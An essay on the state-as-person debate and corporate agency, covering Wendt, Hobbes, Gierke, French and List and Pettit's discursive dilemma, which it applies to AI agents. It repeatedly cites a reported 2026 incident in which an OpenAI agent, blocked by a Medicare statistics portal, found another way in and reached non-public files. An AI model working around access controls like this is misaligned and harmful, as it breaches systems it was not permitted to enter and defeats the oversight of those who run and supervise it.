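# The State-as-Person Debate and Corporate Agency as a Precedent for AI Agency in World Politics

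## What it means to call a state or a machine an actor

The state-as-person debate is a dispute in international relations, the academic study of world politics, about whether a state is an agent in its own right. Diplomats, journalists and scholars routinely write as though it is, saying that states fear their neighbours, keep promises and change their minds. Philosophers debate the same question about companies, churches and other organisations under the heading of corporate or group agency. The question now also arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools, sometimes on computers in another country.

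Consider two sentences about the year 2026. Australia wanted global standards for AI. An OpenAI agent wanted statistics on Australian health spending.

There is public evidence for both. Australia was one of more than 20 countries that signed a joint statement calling for such standards and for human control of AI, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). On 18 June, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had the agent looking for figures on public medical spending. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to certain information, the agent found another way in and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told reporters that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like".

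A signature is part of what makes the sentence about Australia true, but it is one official's act, and most Australians have probably never formed a view on AI standards. Albanese could privately think the standards pointless, and we would still ordinarily say that Australia wants them. The sentence's truth may also depend on the shared intentions of ministers and civil servants, the constitutional rules under which a government commits the whole country, and the readiness of other governments to take the signature as Australia's.

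An AI agent's want could be different things from a state's. It may belong to the OpenAI staff who set the task. It may be a pattern of behaviour, since an agent that works around obstacles acts much as something with a goal would. It may be a fact about the computation inside the model. Or there may be no want at all, and the word may only be a convenient way of talking, as Albanese's "if you like" seems to suggest.

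International relations scholars qualify their talk of states in the same way. The theorist Alexander Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, observed that almost every school in the field, from theorists of power politics to Marxists and feminists, credits states with beliefs, interests and rationality, but that most of these scholars, when pressed, call states persons only in an "as if" sense. Robert Gilpin, whose own theories of power politics depend on states as actors, concluded that "the state does not really exist". Wendt uses "actor" and "person" as synonyms, because the attributes that scholars give to state actors are those of persons. In his terms, calling a state a person means that it has properties people first associate with human beings, such as beliefs, interests and intentions. Corporate personality is a medieval idea, but Western writers did not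 routinely extend it to states until the eighteenth century.

### Three kinds of person

Much of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the word "person." Wendt separates three senses: a psychological person has certain mental or cognitive attributes, a legal person has rights and obligations in a community of law, and a moral person is accountable for its actions under a moral code.

An entity can be a psychological, legal or moral person without being all three. Infants in modern societies are legal persons, but Wendt does not count them as psychological or moral ones. Women have always been psychological persons, but for long periods their societies refused to treat them as legal or moral ones. Wendt suggests that a corporation can be a moral person even if it has no psychology. So the fact that states sign treaties can show that they are legal persons, but not that they have minds.

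Most international relations scholarship relies on the psychological sense of personhood, which Wendt set out to defend for states. He starts from the rational actor model that economists and many political scientists use. Such an actor has an identity that holds together over time, beliefs about its surroundings, and transitive desires, meaning that if it prefers peace to a border dispute and a border dispute to war, it also prefers peace to war. It chooses rationally based on those beliefs and desires, which usually means choosing whatever has the highest expected value. An actor with these properties is intentional, in the sense of goal-directed.

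None of the listed tests requires a living body. Experimenters have successfully used the same model to explain animal behaviour, and the model grew out of an analogy between people and machines. Wendt therefore adds two tests for a person in the full sense: being an organism and being conscious. He thinks scholars ordinarily treat states as passing only the test of purposiveness. He saw machines similarly, writing in 2004 that they might one day be as smart as people but would probably never feel anything.

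Animals have purposes too, so Wendt requires a person's purposiveness to be of a higher grade, "human or 'intelligent' intentionality, whatever that precisely is". He mentions several criteria from the literature without choosing among them, including adapting when circumstances change, acting *for* reasons rather than merely having them, as an animal might, and monitoring and revising one's own aims. The choice does not matter much for Wendt's argument, since a government deliberates in all of these ways or in none, but it matters a lot for a machine. The agent at the Medicare portal adapted to a refusal, but we cannot tell from press reports of the episode whether it monitored or revised any aim of its own.

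### Inner make-up and social recognition

Wendt also distinguishes two sources of personhood. One is internal, consisting of structures and processes inside an individual's own body. Healthy adult humans have the biological and cognitive equipment this requires, and cats and dogs do not. The other is social recognition, in which a society counts an individual as a person and grants the rights that go with that status. Wendt insists that recognition produces real persons. If Jane's society considers her a person, she is one there, with all the material consequences for her life.

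Social recognition as a person does not always match inner capacities. Societies have refused recognition to women and to racial minorities who had every inner capacity that personhood could require. Medieval European courts, conversely, put animals on trial, with juries and punishments, for crimes against God, man or beast, although the animals could not understand the charges or make any use of their standing as defendants. They were persons only to the people in the courtroom, not to themselves. Convention can therefore make almost anything a person, while far fewer things qualify by their inner make-up.

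The same distinction applies to states. International relations scholars distinguish a state's internal sovereignty, its actual political control over a territory, from its external sovereignty, its acceptance by other states as a legal member of their society. In 2004, when Wendt wrote, Taiwan plainly had the first but lacked general recognition, whereas Somalia was a recognised state without a government that controlled the country. Whether Somalia was an actor in those years depends on which kind of sovereignty the question is about.

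The distinction's application to the three senses of "person" is partly settled and partly disputed. Law and morality are social conventions, so for Wendt legal and moral persons owe their status entirely to recognition. A society may require some inner capacity before it grants the status, but the society chooses that requirement. The dispute is over psychological persons. Patrick Jackson, replying to Wendt's earlier work in the same journal forum, held that persons come into being through social practices that treat them as actors. Wendt responds with the example of animals put on trial. If recognition were enough to make something a person, a pig on trial would have been a person in every sense, including having a person's mind, and it was not.

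This is a good answer to the strongest reading of Jackson, but it leaves room for a weaker one. Wendt himself grants that human beings lack the cognitive requirements of personhood at birth and acquire them through long socialisation. So how other people treat a child has some effect on the cognitive capacities it develops.

A legislature could easily make an AI agent a legal person by statute, without changing the machine itself. Courts would have to apply the statute, but no one could tell from the agent's legal status whether it wanted anything.

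### Four answers

The debate about states has produced four positions. On the as-if view, state personhood is a useful fiction, and "Australia wanted global standards" is shorthand for what particular ministers, officials and voters thought and did. On realism about state persons (unrelated to political realism, the theory of power politics), Australia itself had the goal, which depended on its members but was not simply the sum of their goals. On the recognition view, Australia is an actor because governments, courts and ordinary speakers treat it as one, and its wants are whatever they count as its wants. On the view that a state is a conscious subject, Australia has experiences of its own, so it could feel a want as well as pursue one.

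The as-if view and the recognition view are easy to confuse because a holder of either may doubt that a state has a mind of its own. They differ over whether a state without a mind can still really be an actor. An as-if theorist thinks a detailed enough account of individuals could in principle replace talk of state persons. A recognition theorist thinks the practice of treating Australia as an actor has made it one, much as Jane's society has made her a person, and that an account that left out this practice would be incomplete.

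Realists can accept nearly all of that. Wendt calls it self-evident that states become real *for us* once people treat them as persons. Against his critics, he claims that states are also real *for themselves*, and he bases his argument that they really have intentions on their internal organisation. Realists about state intentions need not hold that states are conscious. Contemporary philosophers who defend group intentions, and even group minds, usually explicitly deny that groups have experiences. Wendt took seriously the possibility that states are conscious, but concluded that anyone who holds that reality is ultimately physical cannot defend it.

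All four positions make sense with the OpenAI agent in Australia's place. The reasons for holding them may not survive the swap.

### Goals and responsibility

Calling something an actor can be a way of explaining what it does or a way of holding it to account. Explaining what it does raises the question of what goals, if any, it has. Whether it can bear responsibility for what it has done is a separate question.

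A dog that takes a roast off the kitchen table has a goal if any animal does, and ascribing that goal to it lets us predict quite well what it will do when someone moves the roast to a higher shelf. But nobody thinks the dog has committed theft, and if the roast belonged to a neighbour, the dog's owner pays. Somalia is closer to the reverse case. After its central government collapsed in 1991, it was hard to name anything the Somali state wanted, but it kept its obligations because, under the ordinary rules of international law, a state's treaties and debts outlast its governments.

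In the Medicare portal case too, people described the intrusion in terms of the agent's goals, but the complaint went to the company. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the refusal. OpenAI's spokesperson told Information Age that "our models took actions we did not intend", which attributes the actions to the models and denies that the company intended them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. FBC News reported that Altman admitted by telephone that the company had not done enough.

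People can consistently hold OpenAI responsible for the intrusion whether they believe the agent had a goal of its own or think talk of its goals is nonsense. Part of Albanese's grievance concerns only the conduct of the company and its staff, who did not notify the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion.

In 2004 Wendt confined himself to psychological persons. If he is right, states have goals, but it would take a further argument to show that a state can be a moral agent, an entity that can weigh reasons and act on them and so can have duties and deserve blame.

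### What an AI agent is and who stands behind it

Most AI agents are built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt. An agent adds software that treats some of the model's output as commands to open a web page, run code or save a file. The software carries out each command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command, until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it. Often no person approves the individual steps, so someone who sets a harmless task, such as looking up health statistics, may learn only much later how the agent did it. After other incidents in July, OpenAI began reviewing its models' misbehaviour and found the Medicare episode during that review.

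An agent of this kind involves several parties. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds the model into a product or service and decides which tools it can use. The user gives it the task. The host state is the country with jurisdiction over the company or the computers on which the agent runs. In ordinary commerce, these parties can all be different. A bank in Singapore might use a German software firm's agent, which runs on an American developer's model in an Irish data centre, and a clerk at the bank might be the only person who knows what the agent was told to do.

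The Medicare case was simpler. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal evaluation, so the company was the developer, deployer and user, and its host state was the United States. The affected agency was Services Australia, which runs the portal. Cyprus Mail reports that the Australian investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

Although one company held three of the roles, Australian officials did not treat the legal position as obvious. The Indonesian newspaper *Jawa Pos*, in *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026), reports that the government is working with the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, and the AI Safety Institute on the legal side of the incident, including who is responsible when an agent acts outside its developer's control or the aims the developer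 set.

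## Hobbes's artificial person and the state as a useful fiction

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes built his theory of the state on an answer to an old legal question, whose act it is when one party acts for another. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the victors of the civil war executed the king. Its introduction likens the state to a machine that moves itself by springs and wheels, an artificial man that people have made for their own protection. Chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, explains how this artificial man can act.

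### Authors and actors

Hobbes takes his idea of a person from the theatre, where the Latin *persona* meant a stage mask. For him, a person is anyone who speaks and acts, on a stage or in a court, for himself or for someone else. A person is natural if his words and actions count as his own, and artificial if they count as representing another's. To "personate" someone is to act in his name, as an attorney does for a client.

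The attorney differs from an impostor because he has authority. Hobbes explains authority by analogy with property, saying that an action has an owner, as a field does. He calls the owner of the action its author and the person who performs it the actor. The author has a right to do something and licenses the actor to do it for him.

Suppose a merchant authorises an agent to buy wool. A contract the agent signs for wool binds the merchant as if he had signed it himself. If the agent buys a ship instead, the merchant owes nothing, and a seller who did not check the agent's commission took that risk. If the agent never had a commission, the contract binds only the agent, "there being no author but himself". Similarly, Hobbes holds that if an actor has already promised to obey his author, and the author commands him to break a moral rule, the author is the one who breaks it.

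The historian Quentin Skinner (1999) calls Hobbes's account a theory of attributed action, in which an act done by one party counts as the act of another. *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State* traces the idea to Roman law, which could hold the owner of a ship or shop responsible for what his captain or manager did.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that attributed actions are not actions. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger, the servant hands over the money, not the master. Skinner concedes that the master did not perform the act, but thinks Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that the master is responsible for the payment as if he had made it. That defence works for debts and contracts, but it doesn't justify inferring from "the state declared war" that an entity called the state formed an intention.

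### The bridge and its overseer

Hobbes says that things that cannot think, such as churches, hospitals and bridges, can have representatives, although they cannot authorise anything.

When a town appoints an overseer for a bridge it owns, he may collect tolls, hire a mason and sue a carter who has knocked down the parapet. The law can treat these as the bridge's income, contract and lawsuit. The overseer's authority comes from the town, which as owner has the right to license someone to look after the bridge. In a later Latin work, *De Homine* (1658), Hobbes accepted that an inanimate thing can in this sense be a person, able to hold possessions and go to court. But because ownership itself depends on law, he concluded that nobody could personate a bridge before there was a civil government.

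Guardians act for children and the insane on similar terms, though Hobbes adds that a ward who later recovers his reason becomes the author of his guardian's actions only if he then judges them reasonable. Hobbes's most extreme case is the pagan gods, in whose names state-appointed priests held property and exercised rights, although "an idol is nothing". An entity can therefore own property without having a mind, or even existing.

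### Who owns the state's acts

For Hobbes, a crowd of people becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents all of them, with the consent of each. The person is one because of the unity "of the representer, not the 'unity' of the represented". If the representative is an assembly, the majority speaks for everybody, because the minority's votes cancel an equal number on the other side and the remaining votes are uncontradicted. Hobbes rejects an assembly in which every member has a veto, since it would often be unable to speak.

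Hobbes held that each subject is the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace. He was writing against supporters of Parliament such as Henry Parker, who held that the people as a body had created the king's authority and could take it back. Hobbes answered that the people are not a single body until a sovereign represents them, and that a subject who accuses the sovereign of injuring him is complaining about something he authored himself.

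The theory distinguishes the king, his subjects and the state, and liability for a public act depends on which of them owns it. Suppose the king borrows from foreign bankers to pay for a war and then dies. If the loan was his private act, the bankers must claim against his estate. If it was his subjects' act, each of them may owe a share. If it was the state's, the next ruler must repay it from the treasury.

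Skinner took Hobbes to give the third answer. On his reading, the sovereign is an office-holder who "bears" the person of the state, so his public acts belong to the state. In a lecture published in 1999, Skinner called the state a "purely artificial person", meaning that, like a bridge or a young child, it can act only through a representative and cannot appoint that representative itself. Hobbes says that people may attribute actions to a person "truly or by fiction", and Skinner used this phrase to distinguish the state from a character in a play. No one really gives an order when an actor playing Agamemnon gives one on stage, but the state really does make the laws that the sovereign makes.

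The political theorist David Runciman (2000), in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?*, argued instead that actions can be truly attributed to a represented party only if that party can authorise its representative. Children, bridges and states cannot, so actions are attributed to them by fiction. He still distinguished the state from an imaginary figure like Agamemnon, calling it "a person by fiction, but also a person in the real world".

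The English text favours Runciman, because Hobbes gives the church, the hospital and the bridge as examples of things that people can represent "by fiction". Skinner had thought this phrase misleading and noted that Hobbes rewrote the sentence without it in his Latin translation of 1668. Mónica Brito Vieira reports in *Making Up and Making Real* that Skinner later accepted Runciman's view, and Skinner (2018), in *Hobbes and the Concept of the State*, describes the sovereign as representing the person "by Fiction" of the state.

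If Runciman is right, the state owes the bankers money because officials and taxpayers go on behaving as though it had borrowed. Brito Vieira develops this side of Hobbes, arguing that the fiction lasts only while people believe in it and act on it. She describes subjects as co-authors who share liability for the sovereign's acts but have no authority over them.

The bridge is a difficult model for the state because Hobbes says that bridges cannot have representatives until there is a government, and a state cannot wait for a government to authorise its representative. Johan Olsthoorn, in *Leviathan Inc.*, rejects the claim that personation by fiction creates the commonwealth. On his reading, the sovereign first represents each citizen individually, which turns the crowd into one body, and also bears the person of that body. Marko Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's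 Definition of a Commonwealth*, notes that Hobbes compares the commonwealth to an artificial man and an artificial god but never calls it an artificial or fictitious person. Sean Fleming, in *The two faces of personhood*, treats Hobbes's state as a character and not an actor.

The state has no mind on any of these readings. In *The Elements of Law*, circulated in manuscript in 1640, Hobbes wrote that a body politic is a fictitious body with a fictitious will. He inferred that it could not be unjust, since injustice requires a natural will.

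### Gierke and Maitland against the fiction

Hobbes was reworking a medieval doctrine. Thirteenth-century church lawyers treated a corporation as a *persona ficta*, a fictitious person, and Pope Innocent IV used the idea to protect corporations from excommunication, since they had no souls. William of Ockham, the fourteenth-century English philosopher, objected that a merely imaginary person "does not exist in reality outside the mind" and so could not do anything. Brito Vieira contrasts Ockham with the Italian jurist Bartolus, who agreed that a corporation is not literally a person but thought this irrelevant because it was a person in law.

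Nineteenth-century jurists turned the doctrine into two easily confused theories, one about what a corporate person is and the other about who may create one. Under the fiction theory, which the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny defended, only human beings are persons by nature, and the law treats a corporation as if it were one so that it can own property. Under the concession theory, a corporation gets its legal personality from the state, which can refuse or withdraw it.

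Otto von Gierke, a German legal historian, rejected both. He studied the guilds, villages and towns of medieval Germany, many of which had governed themselves and held property without first getting a ruler's licence, and concluded that such groups were real persons, which the law recognised rather than created. Frederic William Maitland, the historian of English law, translated part of his work in 1900 and summarised the thesis in a long introduction. He wrote that Gierke's fellowship is "no fiction, no symbol, no piece of the State's machinery", but a living thing with a will of its own. On this view, its officers are its organs, and it acts through them as a man acts through his hand.

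For Hobbes, a company director would be an actor representing someone else, and we could ask who authorized him, whereas for Gierke a board's decision is the company's own, so the company itself can intend something and do wrong. The difference mattered in practice in England in 1901, when the House of Lords allowed the Taff Vale railway company to sue a trade union over a strike, although the union was not a corporation. Anyone who held that groups are real persons could easily explain why the union had to answer for its officials' conduct, but the unions wanted to be left alone and had little reason to welcome that explanation.

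Fiction theorists replied that a will needs a mind. When a board votes five to four, there are nine individual wills and a rule for counting votes, and it is hard to identify a separate will that belongs to the board. The comparison with organs also fails in an important respect, because directors, unlike hands, have their own purposes. Concession theorists worried that if groups could become persons without the state's permission, a legislature would seem to owe recognition to any well-organised conspiracy. Hobbes shared this fear, and in *Leviathan* he compared corporations to worms inside the body of the commonwealth.

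Gierke's side made the strong objection that the concession theory cannot account for the state. If personality is always granted, someone must have granted the state's. On Brito Vieira's reading, Hobbes faced this difficulty because the commonwealth made the civil law and so could not owe its personality to that law. He therefore relied on the natural capacity of individuals to represent themselves and to authorise others to represent them. Scholars still disagree about what this implies for companies. Some read Hobbes as a concession theorist, whereas *Who speaks for the corporation?* (2024) defends a Hobbesian theory in which shareholders form one corporate person by authorising an assembly to act for them, and bear the ultimate responsibility for what it does.

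The American philosopher John Dewey argued in 1926 that the debate over corporate personality rested on a mistake. He thought that "person" in law could mean whatever bears rights and duties, and that each theory had served opposite political causes. Many lawyers were content to take the question no further.

### How international relations came to the as-if view

By the mid-twentieth century, the idea of the state as an organism was associated with fascism, and few social scientists wanted to revive it. Usage had changed too. In *Thomas Hobbes and the person of the state*, Skinner (2015) observes that English-speaking political theorists now use "state" and "government" almost as synonyms, and so no longer discuss the state as a person distinct from the government. Someone who thinks this way will naturally point to officials when asked what a state is.

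Arnold Wolfers, a Swiss-American scholar, defended the state as the main actor in world politics in his 1959 essay *The Actors in International Politics*. He compared the conventional picture of world politics to a billiard table on which closed, solid states collide. Other scholars wanted to replace this picture with the psychology of individuals, in the spirit of UNESCO's constitution, which traces wars to "the minds of men". Wolfers agreed that only human beings have desires and intentions. But he argued that people who act for a state behave differently than they would in private, because they identify with the state and take its interests as their guide, so a psychology that ignored states would explain little of what statesmen do. He still looked at individuals where their differences affected policy, and allowed that the Vatican or an oil company could sometimes be an actor as well.

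Graham Allison, an American political scientist, tested the conventional picture on the Cuban Missile Crisis, first in a 1969 article and then in *Essence of Decision* (1971). In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison explained these events with three models.

In the rational actor model, the analyst treats each government as one person and asks what purpose would explain its behaviour. The Soviet Union, for example, might have placed missiles in Cuba to defend the island, or to make up cheaply for its shortage of long-range missiles. Either aim required secrecy until the missiles were ready. Yet the sites lacked camouflage, and their layout followed a pattern that American analysts already knew from sites in the Soviet Union.

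Allison's organisational model makes this less puzzling. A government is a collection of large organisations, each with its own routines, and the crews in Cuba built missile sites as they had always built them. In his model of governmental politics, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and stakes. The American blockade came out of a week of argument among advisers, some of whom had first wanted an air strike.

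Allison thought analysts needed all three models, and he did not claim to have refuted the first. Readers could still fairly take his book as showing that "the Soviet Union decided" is shorthand for a longer explanation, but it does not show that the explanation ends with individuals. The missile crews belonged to the Soviet armed forces, which were also a group, and Wendt points out that anyone who reduces states to their bureaucracies must then reduce the bureaucracies to people.

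Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist of power politics, treated states as single agents because the assumption was useful, and he did not ask whether it was true. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) sets aside what happens inside states and relies on an analogy with microeconomics. Economists treat a firm as a single agent that maximises profit, though they know that real firms contain quarrelling managers who want other things. The simplification works because firms that lose money in the market close, and the survivors tend to behave as profit-maximisers would, however they are run internally. Waltz argued that states face similar pressure because no higher authority protects them. Those that neglect their security suffer for it, and others copy the successful. He therefore assumed that states are unitary and want at least to survive, and he predicted that they would balance against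 concentrations of power whatever their ideologies.

Robert Gilpin stated the metaphysical view that usually accompanies this method. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he wrote that, strictly speaking, only individuals and coalitions of individuals have interests, and he traced a state's objectives mainly to its ruling coalition. A few years later, Richard Ashley accused Waltz and his allies of taking the state's unity for granted. In his reply, published in 1984, Gilpin said that the state does not really exist. He meant this as a concession that required no change to his theory, in which he could still refer to states as before.

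International relations scholars also had a professional motive for not pursuing the question further. Their discipline studies relations between states, and Colin Wight (2009) argues in *Agency* that without the state as an agent, international theory could not be distinguished from political theory.

### The case for the fiction

As-if theorists can defend their position in two steps, the first of which concerns models. Astronomers calculate an orbit as if a planet's whole mass sat at its centre, without believing that it does. The economist Milton Friedman made the same point in 1953 about expert billiard players, whose shots can be predicted by assuming that they work out the geometry, even though they do not. Likewise, treating France as a single chooser is useful if it correctly predicts that France will seek allies against a rising neighbour. When such models fail, as they did over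 the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, analysts can study ministries and ministers instead, without deciding whether France has a mind.

The second step is reductionism, the claim that everything true of a group can be restated, without loss, as truths about its members and their relations. The as-if theorist must hold that a long sentence about ministers and diplomats could replace "Australia wanted global standards", but does not have to write that sentence out. Everyone already accepts that individuals exist, so the account adds nothing mysterious.

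Wendt rejects the view that the state is a useful fiction, but sees a moral attraction in it. If states are nothing over and above their members, individuals are the ultimate bearers of rights, and nobody can justify sacrificing them to the interests of the state itself. This explains some of the view's appeal to liberals, though it is not evidence that the view is true. Wendt concludes that if states turn out to be irreducible to their members, liberals will have to defend individual rights on other grounds.

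### What remains unexplained

Wendt objects to the first step because it would be a miracle if a mere fiction predicted so well. Maitland had challenged the second, reductionist step much earlier, in a 1903 lecture. He asked his audience to imagine that they had lent money to a country called Nusquamia, and to translate "Nusquamia owes you money" into statements about the duties of particular living people. It cannot mean that each Nusquamian owes a fraction of the sum, since no lender thinks he could collect it from a passer-by in the capital. It cannot mean that the finance minister owes it either, because the debt will remain after he leaves office.

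A reductionist who refers to roles instead, saying that whoever is finance minister must arrange payment from public funds, still hasn't removed the state from the translation, because "finance minister" and "public funds" make sense only by reference to the Nusquamian state. The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum made a similar argument in 1955 about a customer withdrawing money from a bank. We can describe one person passing a slip of paper to another, but we have to mention the bank to explain why the second person hands over cash.

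The reductionist's best reply is that institutions consist of habits and expectations, such as taxpayers' willingness to pay and officials' readiness to obey whoever holds a certain post. Maitland's puzzle does not rule this out, but it makes the translation far longer than a list of officials, and the translation has to cover people who were not born when the loan was made. Waltz and Gilpin did not need such an account for their purposes and did not supply one.

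Their fiction also serves a different purpose from Hobbes's. Theorists can test whether Waltz's model predicts what states do. Hobbes's rules determine whether an act belongs to a state, and an act can belong to a state even if the state later acts against it. In 1919 the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, but in 1931 Norway occupied part of the island's east coast. Treating Ihlen's statement as Norway's promise would have led a theorist to predict Norwegian policy wrongly, yet in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that the statement bound Norway.

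## How a group can hold a view that its members do not

Nineteenth-century fiction theorists saw no company will behind a board's five-to-four vote, only nine people's wills and a rule for counting them. In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, that rules of this kind give a company its intentions. Every corporation, he wrote, has an internal decision structure made up of an organisational chart and recognition rules. The chart shows who holds which post, who reports to whom and whose approval a decision needs. The recognition rules, which mostly come from company policy, determine when an officer's act counts as the company's. French likened the chart to a grammar of corporate decisions and the rules to their logic.

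In French's example, three Gulf Oil executives, with reports from lower departments in front of them, vote for the company to join a uranium cartel. French borrows an idea from Donald Davidson, the American philosopher of action, that one event can be intentional under one description and not under another. A woman who switches on a lamp may also alert a burglar outside. This is a single event, but she intended only to switch on the lamp. In the same way, the executives' votes are also, under the company's rules, Gulf Oil's decision to join the cartel. One executive may have voted yes to please a superior, but the company can still have joined for profit, because that is the reason given in its policy.

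French's critics included Larry May, who held that a corporation acts only vicariously, through people, and Thomas Donaldson, who pointed out that a cat stalking a mouse has intentions but nobody considers it a moral agent. *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann 2006) discusses both objections. Donaldson's concerns blame, which requires more than intention, while May's bears on whether corporate intentions exist. If Gulf Oil intends whatever its executives vote for, French may only have found a new name for their decision. His example cannot settle this, because the executives vote on a single question and the company's answer matches theirs. A stronger argument needs a case in which the group's view differs from its members' views.

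### A cabinet votes on its reasons

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two American legal scholars, found cases in which a court with several judges can hold a view that most of its judges do not. A court should hold a defendant liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One majority of the judges may find the contract valid and a different majority may find a breach, while only one judge believes both. In *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that the problem extends far beyond courts.

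Suppose a security cabinet of three ministers must decide whether to attack a neighbouring state. They have agreed to attack if and only if the neighbour broke an arms treaty and such a breach would justify an attack.

| | Did the neighbour break the treaty? | Would a breach justify a strike? | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign minister | Yes | No | No |
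| Prime minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister's views are consistent. But if the cabinet adopts the majority view in every column, it will announce that the neighbour broke the treaty, that a breach justifies a strike, and that it will not strike. The government could not then give an ally a coherent explanation of its decision.

The legal scholars saw a choice between voting on the conclusion, which here leads to peace, and voting on the premises, which leads to war. List and Pettit draw a more general lesson, which they call the discursive dilemma. Sometimes a group cannot both reflect its members' views on each question and keep its own positions consistent with one another.

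A group can even hold a view that none of its members holds. In another of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each of them doubts a different one of these claims, so a majority of two to one accepts each claim, but none of them favours the sacrifice.

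The votes can also be months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. By September, its earlier votes have left it little choice but to make the cuts, whatever most members now prefer. Governments are constantly in this position because they inherit treaties and statements from predecessors who answered to different majorities. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that every group with avowed purposes will face the dilemma and will have to resolve it by making the group's positions rational, even when this overrides its members' views.

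This is a difficulty for Hobbes, who thought an assembly could speak for a people because opposing votes cancel out and leave the majority uncontradicted. His reasoning works for a single question, but when questions are connected, the majority on one can contradict the majorities on the others.

### The impossibility theorem

The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit prove a theorem about every procedure that turns members' judgments on a set of connected propositions into group judgments on the same propositions. The set must contain two basic propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its denial. For the cabinet, P is that the neighbour broke the treaty and Q is that a breach would justify a strike. Accepting "P and Q" amounts to favouring the strike.

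They assume that each member's judgments meet three requirements of rationality, and they require the same of the group's judgments. Completeness means accepting, for each proposition in the set, either the proposition or its denial. Consistency means never accepting both. Deductive closure means accepting any proposition in the set that follows from others one has accepted, so a minister who accepts P and accepts Q also accepts "P and Q".

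The theorem then places three conditions on the procedure. Universal domain requires it to work for any combination of members' rational judgments. Anonymity requires it to treat members alike, so that if the foreign minister and the prime minister exchanged all their opinions, the cabinet's position would stay the same. Systematicity requires it to treat propositions alike. The cabinet's judgment on the treaty may depend only on what ministers think about the treaty, and if the same ministers accept two propositions, the cabinet must accept both or neither.

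List and Pettit show that no procedure for a group of two or more members can satisfy universal domain, anonymity and systematicity while always producing judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

Most of the proof is in the cabinet's table. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters. "The neighbour broke the treaty", "a breach would justify a strike" and "no strike" each have two supporters, so the cabinet must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to favour the strike, since it has rejected "no strike". But favouring the strike entails that the neighbour broke the treaty, which the cabinet has also rejected.

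The same problem arises in larger groups with an odd number of members. We can add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who denies both, and each pair adds one supporter to each of P, Q and the denial of "P and Q". If exactly half the members of an even-numbered group accept "P and Q" and the other half deny it, the proposition and its denial have equal support. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which leaves its views incomplete.

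Anonymity and universal domain are hard to object to. Systematicity is easier to dispute, as List and Pettit admit, because a group might have good reason to treat a question of fact differently from the decision that depends on it.

### What real bodies give up

A body that keeps its positions coherent has to break at least one of these rules. It could give up universal domain and hope that discussion brings members' views closer together. List had shown in his doctoral thesis that the views are close enough if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. Majority voting then gives the group the views of the person in the middle, and that person's views are coherent. The three ministers cannot form such a line, and no constitution can guarantee that a group's members will be able to.

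Giving up anonymity means letting one person or body make the final decision. If that person is the prime minister, there will be no strike. List and Pettit see this arrangement in companies, where directors have the authority to keep the company's positions consistent unless shareholders revolt.

If the cabinet gives up systematicity, it can vote on the treaty and on the justification, then derive its decision from the answers. The result is a strike that two of the three ministers oppose. This procedure suits courts and committees that must publish reasons, but the group has to agree on which questions are the premises, and logic does not determine that. A minister who is more certain that the strike is wrong than that the neighbour broke the treaty could start from the conclusion and revise her view of the treaty. So whoever decides which questions come first may also decide the policy.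 The procedure also gives members a motive to misreport their views. The foreign minister believes that the neighbour broke the treaty, but she can stop the strike by voting that it did not.

A group could instead give up completeness and take a position only with overwhelming support. Its positions are guaranteed to be consistent if that support must exceed (k − 1)/k of the members, where k is the number of questions. With three questions, the cabinet would need more than two thirds, which means all three members, and so would have no view about the treaty, the justification or the strike. List and Pettit describe such a group as being in "suspended animation". Hobbes made a similar complaint about assemblies in which everybody has a veto. The remaining options are to tolerate contradictions or to ignore what follows from the group's positions, and List and Pettit dismiss both because such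 positions could hardly guide action.

Most working bodies therefore decide on the premises or give somebody the last word, and many do some of each.

### What makes a group an agent

List and Pettit use these results in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that some companies, churches and states really are agents. They define an agent as a system that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can process both and act when the world does not match its motivations. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. The standard is deliberately low and does not require feelings, and List has since applied it to AI systems.

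A cabinet can meet the conditions for agency, since it can have a finding about a treaty, a policy on breaches, and an army to enforce that policy. The harder question is whether the finding and the policy are more than a summary of what the ministers think.

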